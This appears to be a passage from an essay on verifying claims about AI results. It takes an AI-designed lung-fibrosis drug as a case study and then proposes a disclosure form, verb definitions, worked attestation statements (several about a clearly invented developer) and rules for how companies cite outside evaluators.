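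A drug that improves a surrogate measure may or may not help patients. The lung cancer drug Iressa won approval because it shrank tumours, but a later trial found that it did not reduce deaths, and the FDA restricted its use to certain patients. The cholesterol drug Zetia carried a statement that its effect on heart disease and deaths "has not been determined". A large trial, IMPROVE-IT, later found that adding Zetia to standard treatment modestly reduced heart attacks and strokes. The earlier statement was accurate, but it was not evidence that the drug didn't work.

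### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its PandaOmics software identified the protein TNIK as a target, and its Chemistry42 software generated and optimised a molecule to block it. In July 2026 the company announced a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before an application for approval, and in September it reported giving the drug to the first patient.

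The FDA granted rentosertib orphan drug designation in February 2023, according to Respiratory Therapy. This designation encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases and is not an approval. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* reported that Insilico had received "FDA approval" before its US study, but the FDA had only allowed that study to begin. The Phase 3 trial has two registry numbers, which confirm only that it has two registry entries. Peer reviewers at Nature Medicine assessed the paper on the Phase 2a trial, but they would normally have accepted the underlying data without verifying them.

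The best evidence so far comes from the Phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. This result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

The Phase 3 trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors will know who is getting the drug. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional". The company expects initial results in December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030.

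If the trial succeeds, it will be strong evidence that rentosertib improves the outcome the trial measures. Trials for this disease usually measure loss of lung capacity, so the result may not show whether patients live longer.

The trial can't measure how much AI contributed, because it compares a drug with a placebo, not AI with other ways of finding drugs. The trial would be identical if a chemist had thought of the same molecule without AI. A failed trial wouldn't show that AI had contributed little either, since many drugs that people find also fail.

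### How to measure the AI's contribution

*AI Meets IPF*, a post about the Phase 2a results, says the target and the drug's design were "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". Insilico's own account allows for more human involvement. TNIK ranked first in one "discovery scenario", for a particular class of proteins, which suggests the software could have produced other lists for other scenarios, and somebody presumably chose this one. The company also says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in a typical programme, so laboratory results probably helped decide which one became the drug.

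To examine this, an attestor would need dated records of every ranking the software produced, the settings used, the molecules it proposed and any changes that chemists made. These records could show what the software and the chemists each contributed, but not whether people would have found the drug without the software. To find that out, researchers could give the software and a panel of experts the same data, have each choose 20 targets, and have all 40 tested by laboratory staff who don't know whether the software or the experts chose each one.

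Insilico says it reaches a preclinical candidate, a molecule ready for the final tests before human trials, in an average of 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years traditionally. On those figures, AI saves one to three years. But Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come nearly 11 years later. The chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the early stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

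The saving may well be real, but the company made the comparison itself. An outsider would need to know which traditional projects it covers, whether their targets were equally difficult, and when timing began. A project looks much faster if timing begins after somebody has chosen the target. The most convincing test would randomly assign similar targets to teams with and without the software, fix the start and end points in advance, and count the projects that never produced a candidate. That would be expensive, so a more realistic option is to match Insilico's projects with similar ones at other companies and take the dates from laboratory records.

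Even an approved drug would be weak evidence that AI finds better drugs in general. Insilico has nominated 31 preclinical candidates, and regulators have allowed 13 of them into human trials. According to Woloshin and Schwartz, fewer than 10 per cent of drugs in early trials eventually win FDA approval. If each of the 13 had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one approval would be about 75 per cent (1 − 0.9¹³), even if AI had not improved the odds. A fair test of whether AI finds better drugs would follow all 13, including any that the company drops, and compare their success rate with that of similar drugs that entered trials in the same years.

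## Proposed wording for statements about AI results

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's rule on how companies may cite a clearance, and outsiders who check AI results have no standard form for saying what they checked. The form, definitions and sample statements below are proposals that no contest, evaluator or company has adopted.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is the closest earlier template. It proposes that every report on an AI evaluation state who the evaluators are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The paper scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 (no information) to 2 (thorough information). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment.

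Many of those reports came from developers describing their own models, so payment matters less for them. But the seven from METR, Apollo Research (another evaluator) and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero for selection and payment. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

### The form

The proposed form covers much of the same material. It emphasizes more strongly how the attestor knows each fact, and it ends with a sentence for others to quote.

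| Field | What the attestor writes |
|---|---|
| Attestor | Who did the work, and whether any organisation has approved the statement |
| Claim examined | The single claim that the work addressed |
| System version | Model, settings and scaffold, or "not known" |
| Criteria | The marking scheme, threshold or other rule, and where to read it |
| Work done | Each step, how many people took part, how long it took and who chose the steps |
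| Grounds | For each fact, whether the attestor watched it, tested it or heard it from the claimant |
| Not examined | Every part of the public claim that the work left out |
| Ties | Money, free access, sponsorship, job offers and any right to approve the text |
| Redactions | What kind of material the claimant removed, and whether the conclusion depends on it |
| Date | When the work took place, and what change would put the statement out of date |
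| Sentence to quote | One sentence that others may repeat in full |

An attestor with nothing to report should write "none", because readers can't tell whether an empty field means "none" or "we would rather not say".

The second field may be the hardest to fill in because, as Cotra points out, AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or disprove. An attestor asked to support "our model is safe" should either write down a narrower claim that it can examine, such as "the model refused all 500 of these requests", or decline the job.

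For the date field, Staufer and colleagues suggest changes that could make an evaluation obsolete, including substantial further training, new components around the model, or a different use.

A sentence meant for quotation should state its main limit early or build it into the grammar. METR's one-sentence summary of its review of Anthropic's August risk report puts the agreement first and the reservation second, so a hurried editor could quote only the agreement. A limit that is part of a noun phrase, as in "two markers who had not seen the system", is harder to cut.

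### Verbs with fixed meanings

| Verb | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | We watched it happen, for the stated time | Anything out of our sight |
| Reran | We repeated the test ourselves on the stated version, and we report every run | What happened in the claimant's own run |
| Graded | We marked each answer against the stated criteria | Who or what produced it |
| Reviewed | We read a named document and judged whether its evidence supports its conclusion | Whether the evidence is genuine |
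| Was told | The claimant said so and we did not check | Whether it is true |

Other plain verbs, such as "counted" and "interviewed", need no definition, but "reviewed" needs one because accountants use the word for limited assurance. The definition of "reviewed" requires more than reading. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, a US standard for agreed-upon procedures, merely reading a company's assertion is not enough work to report on.

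The same standard gives examples of good and bad descriptions of findings. If an accountant checks a sample for goods shipped after 31 December and finds none, the accountant should report that no shipment date in the sample was after 31 December. The accountant should not write "nothing came to my attention", or use "approximated" when they could give the difference between two numbers. An olympiad marker should likewise report "five proofs earned 7 points and one earned 0" before mentioning medals.

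Four words need a definition every time an attestor uses them:

- "Certified" should come with the name of the standard and of the body that issued the certificate.
- "Validated" needs a threshold that the system passed. Many tests, including the British one for weapons scanners, don't have one.
- "Official" should be replaced by the name of whoever made the decision, such as a contest's jury, its president or one marker.
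- "Independent" can refer to money, control or access. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet the financial part of that definition and still need the company's permission to do its work.

The IAASB warns that if a company's auditor takes on a separate agreed-upon procedures job, readers may assume that the auditor is independent for that job too. Listing a reviewer's ties to the company is therefore safer than calling the reviewer "independent".

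The next five sections apply the form. The fourth uses METR's real assessment of Anthropic, but METR has neither written nor approved the wording. The other four are about an invented developer, Larch, and its model Larch 3, and all their details are made up.

### Olympiad proofs from an unseen system

Weak version: "Larch 3's proofs were officially certified as gold-medal standard."

Proposed version:

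> We are two coordinators from the 2027 olympiad, acting for ourselves, and we graded six proofs that Larch emailed to us on 20 July. We each read every proof, using the attached marking schemes for the students' scripts, and then agreed on the scores. Five proofs earned 7 points each and one earned 0, for a total of 35 out of 42. The students' threshold for gold was 33. Larch told us that Larch 3 wrote the proofs without human help, in one attempt per problem. We did not see the system run or examine who or what wrote the proofs, how many attempts it took or how much computing it used. The olympiad's Jury has not approved these scores. Larch did not pay us or remove anything from this statement, but it sponsors the olympiad. This statement is dated 22 July 2027. Anyone quoting it can use the sentence "Two olympiad coordinators who had not seen Larch's system gave full marks to five of the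 six proofs that Larch sent them."

| Weak wording | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "officially" | "two coordinators, acting for themselves" | Two markers' opinion is not a decision by the Jury |
| "certified" | "graded" | The coordinators marked proofs and issued no certificate |
| "Larch 3's proofs" | "proofs that Larch emailed to us" | They knew who sent the proofs, but not who wrote them |
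| "gold-medal standard" | 35 points, with the students' threshold | The points are the finding, and readers can make the comparison |
| No mention of method | What Larch said, and what nobody examined | Readers might otherwise assume that the markers had checked the method |
| No mention of ties | The sponsorship | Readers can decide whether it matters |

### A contest entry from the company's offices

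Weak version: "Larch 3 won gold at the programming olympiad under official supervision."

Proposed version:

> The contest's technical committee scored programs that Larch submitted from its own offices on 3 and 5 August 2027. Our server sent Larch the problems when the students received them, accepted up to 50 submissions per problem and closed after five hours each day. Larch's programs earned 531 out of 600 points under the students' scoring rules, which we attach. Students needed 420 for gold. Larch told us that it ran Larch 3 without internet search, restarted it twice after server failures and gave it no other help. We had no observer in Larch's offices and have not read its logs. The score carries no medal and does not count in the students' ranking. Larch paid an entry fee of €10,000 and removed nothing from this statement. We issued this statement on 9 August 2027 and will update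 it if we receive the logs. Anyone quoting the result can use the sentence "Working from its own offices without an observer, Larch scored 531 out of 600 on our problems."

The committee removed "won gold" because only the students competed for medals. It replaced "under official supervision" with the conditions it can state firmly because its server enforced them: the release of the problems, the time limit and the number of submissions. It reports the two restarts so that readers know Larch supplied the explanation for them. In the quotable sentence, the committee credits the score to Larch, not Larch 3, because it knows which account sent the programs but not which model wrote them.

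The statement could become stronger later. The IOAI plans to mark the entries in its AI track ranking whose output process the jury verified. A contest that did the same could publish every score promptly without implying that it had checked them all equally well.

### A benchmark rerun on a named version

Weak version: "Independent testing validates Larch 3's record score on FieldBench."

Proposed version:

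> Our staff reran FieldBench 2, our set of 400 private problems, on 9 October 2027. We used the model that Larch's public service offered as "larch-3-0915", at its high setting, with a limit of 100,000 tokens per answer and our own published scaffold. We ran the test once. The model's answers matched our answer key on 336 problems, or 84 per cent, and the run used 31 million tokens. Larch reports 91 per cent from its own run with its own scaffold, which we did not examine. We cannot tell which model answered behind that name, or whether Larch had trained it on similar problems. Larch gave us free credits for the run but had no right to approve or redact this text. The score no longer applies if Larch changes the model behind the name. This statement is dated 12 October 2027. We suggest quoting the result as "In one run with our standard scaffold, larch-3-0915 solved 84 per cent of FieldBench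 2 at its high setting."

Readers would take "validates" to mean that the testers had reproduced Larch's 91 per cent. With 400 problems, chance is unlikely to explain the seven-point gap between the testers' result and Larch's, but the different scaffolds might. The testers also dropped "record" because they had run no other models for comparison.

The exact model name and setting let others repeat the test. The word "once" makes clear that the testers did not pick the best of several runs. The details about credits and approval replace the word "independent".

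### An inside assessment with redactions

Weak version: "Independent evaluators have confirmed that AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research."

Proposed version:

> METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise us. We guess that AI caused most of the current acceleration, but we are much less sure of that. The equivalent of about two and a half of our staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied, including results from unreleased models. We did not assess how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Anthropic did not pay us, but it gave us free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a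 colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that we found most informative. Readers can check part of our reasoning about the rate, but must rely on our judgement for much of the rest. This statement is dated 5 November 2026 and can be quoted as "Using evidence that Anthropic has largely redacted, METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025."

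The draft says "estimated" where the weak version says "confirmed", because METR produced a new figure rather than checking one of Anthropic's. It replaces "research" with improvement on well-specified tasks, which is what METR estimated. It also replaces "doubled" with a range and a comparison period, so that readers know how much faster the improvement was and compared with when. METR would still need to add how far it checked the data Anthropic supplied.

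The draft also separates the acceleration from its cause, because the weak version presents both as equally certain. It replaces the word "independent" with the facts about tokens and the job offer. METR says it relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't mitigate, so it already collects this information.

The sentence to quote mentions the redactions because they affect how much of the reasoning outsiders can check. A headline can mention them too, as in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), "Anthropic models advance 1.9 times faster in tests, but company restricts study evidence".

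### One AI-suggested hypothesis in the laboratory

Weak version: "University experiments validate Larch 3's discovery of a liver treatment."

Proposed version:

> On 2 March 2027, Larch sent our laboratory twelve hypotheses. We tested one, that a known drug reduces scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue, and chose it because we had the drug in stock. Before we began, we fixed the sample size, the measurement and the smallest reduction that would count as support, which was 20 per cent. Scarring was on average 31 per cent lower in 24 treated samples than in 24 untreated ones. The technician who measured it did not know which samples had been treated. We wrote the attached prompt, but we did not see the system run. Larch told us that Larch 3 produced the hypotheses and that we received all of them. We have not tested the other eleven, given the drug to any animal or patient, or looked for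 earlier reports of the idea. Larch paid for materials, and two of us are co-authors on its paper. Larch removed nothing from this statement, which is dated 14 June 2027 and may be quoted as "Larch sent us twelve hypotheses. We tested one, and our results in lab-grown liver tissue supported it."

The laboratory replaced "validate" with a description of the experiment, including a threshold it had set in advance. It avoided "discovery" because it hadn't checked whether the idea was new, and "treatment" because it had tested tissue, not patients. It credited the hypotheses to Larch because it hadn't seen Larch 3 produce them.

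The statement gives the number of hypotheses, twelve, because one successful experiment does not show how often the system was right. If the other eleven hypotheses are wrong, it was right about 8 per cent of the time, and if they are all correct, it was right every time. The statement also gives the reason for choosing this hypothesis, because the result would be a poorer guide to the other eleven if Larch had picked the one it was surest of. It also identifies who wrote the prompt, which could have pointed towards the answer, and who paid.

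### The argument for precise wording

Statements like these are worth using if readers assume the attestor checked more than it did, if stating the limits corrects some of those assumptions, if people who quote the statements keep the limits, and if including them takes little effort.

The wording and appearance of a statement can probably mislead readers about what it attests to. Experiments on drug labels found that one flattering word made people think a drug worked better. Accountants have long worried about similar mistakes, though their rules reflect professional concern rather than a measured effect. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* warns that readers may take a document for a formal attestation report because it looks like one. EY (2019) explains that US standard-setters added disclosures to agreed-upon procedures reports because users might misunderstand them.

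Nobody seems to have tested this with AI results, but the experiment would be simple. Researchers could show one group the weak olympiad statement and another the proposed one, then ask both groups whether the markers had checked for human help. About 350 people would probably be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 45 per cent in the share who wrongly say yes.

If readers do infer too much, an attestor could also exploit precise wording by doing very little work, describing it accurately and still lending its name to a grand announcement. Under *AT Section 201*, the readers named in a report accept the risk that the procedures are too limited for their purposes and that they might misunderstand the findings. But those readers agreed to the procedures beforehand, which the public has not done with an AI evaluation.

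The form doesn't solve this problem, because it requires an attestor to state who chose the steps and what they left out but sets no minimum amount of work. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes can let organisations meet their commitments in form but not in substance. Better wording can't prevent this, so an attestor should turn down a job if the missing part could easily reverse a reader's conclusion, as a company's debts could when an accountant counts only its assets.

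There is fairly good evidence that stating limits helps. Short explanations of what drug approval does not establish led more people to choose the better-supported drug. One objection is that people stop reading standard text, and many users of audit reports look only for a clean opinion. The proposed wording partly meets this objection, because "we have not tested the other eleven" applies to one experiment and is more informative than a general disclaimer. But if a contest copied the same limits into its statement every year, they would soon become boilerplate.

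It is less certain that reporters will keep the limits when they quote a statement. In the British trial with press offices, most news stories left out separate caveats, and asking the offices to reword the main claim improved headlines only slightly. Reporters also described Google's "gold-medal standard" as a win. A careful sentence gives willing reporters something accurate to copy, but others will write their own. Even if news stories drop the limits entirely, the proposed wording still helps buyers, regulators and reporters who read the statement itself.

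Completing the form costs a professional evaluator little. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered much of what the form requires in two short paragraphs. They disclosed that they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, that their review was "relatively lightweight" and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. They also said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that its feedback had changed none of their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic audit of an AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000. If the form took a day of staff time worth $2,000, it would add less than 1 per cent to that cost.

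Olympiad coordinators may be marking a company's proofs as a favour after a long week, so the company could fill in the fields about its own system and ties. The coordinators would then describe their work and its limits and write the sentence to quote. A contest could pay them for this time out of entry fees. A coordinator who doesn't have time for this can still grade the proofs, but should tell the company not to cite the result.

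The form can't stop a company from choosing a less careful attestor. It might even make this more likely, since one who insists on listing the limits is less useful for advertising than one who will write "validated". A company can also drop out of an assessment. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that the companies could have left silently at any time. The *Frontier Risk Report* calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

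### Rules for citing a statement

Dropped caveats and the choice of attestor therefore need rules for the company that does the citing:

1. Where a company first names the attestor, it prints the approved sentence in full and links to the whole statement.
2. It does not describe the attestor's work in other words without written consent, much as US law requires an expert's consent in a share offering.
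3. If the company breaks either rule, the attestor publishes a correction next to the original statement.
4. The company discloses every other outsider it asked to examine the same claim, including any whose work it ended early.

Contests could adopt the first three rules immediately by making them conditions of entry. The IOAI already reserves comparisons between AI models and human contestants for itself, and it states in its disclaimer that a ranking is not an endorsement. Evaluators have less leverage because the company controls their access, but they could put the rules in their contracts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its own summary of an audit if the auditor attests that the summary is fair. This would suit companies that find the approved sentence too stiff. They also recommend standard terms of engagement to make it harder for companies to shop for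 a favourable auditor.

The fourth rule is the hardest to enforce, because a contest or evaluator may never learn who else the company approached. Large customers, investors and regulators are better placed to ask, and could disregard an outside statement until the company answers. The rules would not bind news organisations, but many reporters work from the company's announcement, which would include the approved sentence.
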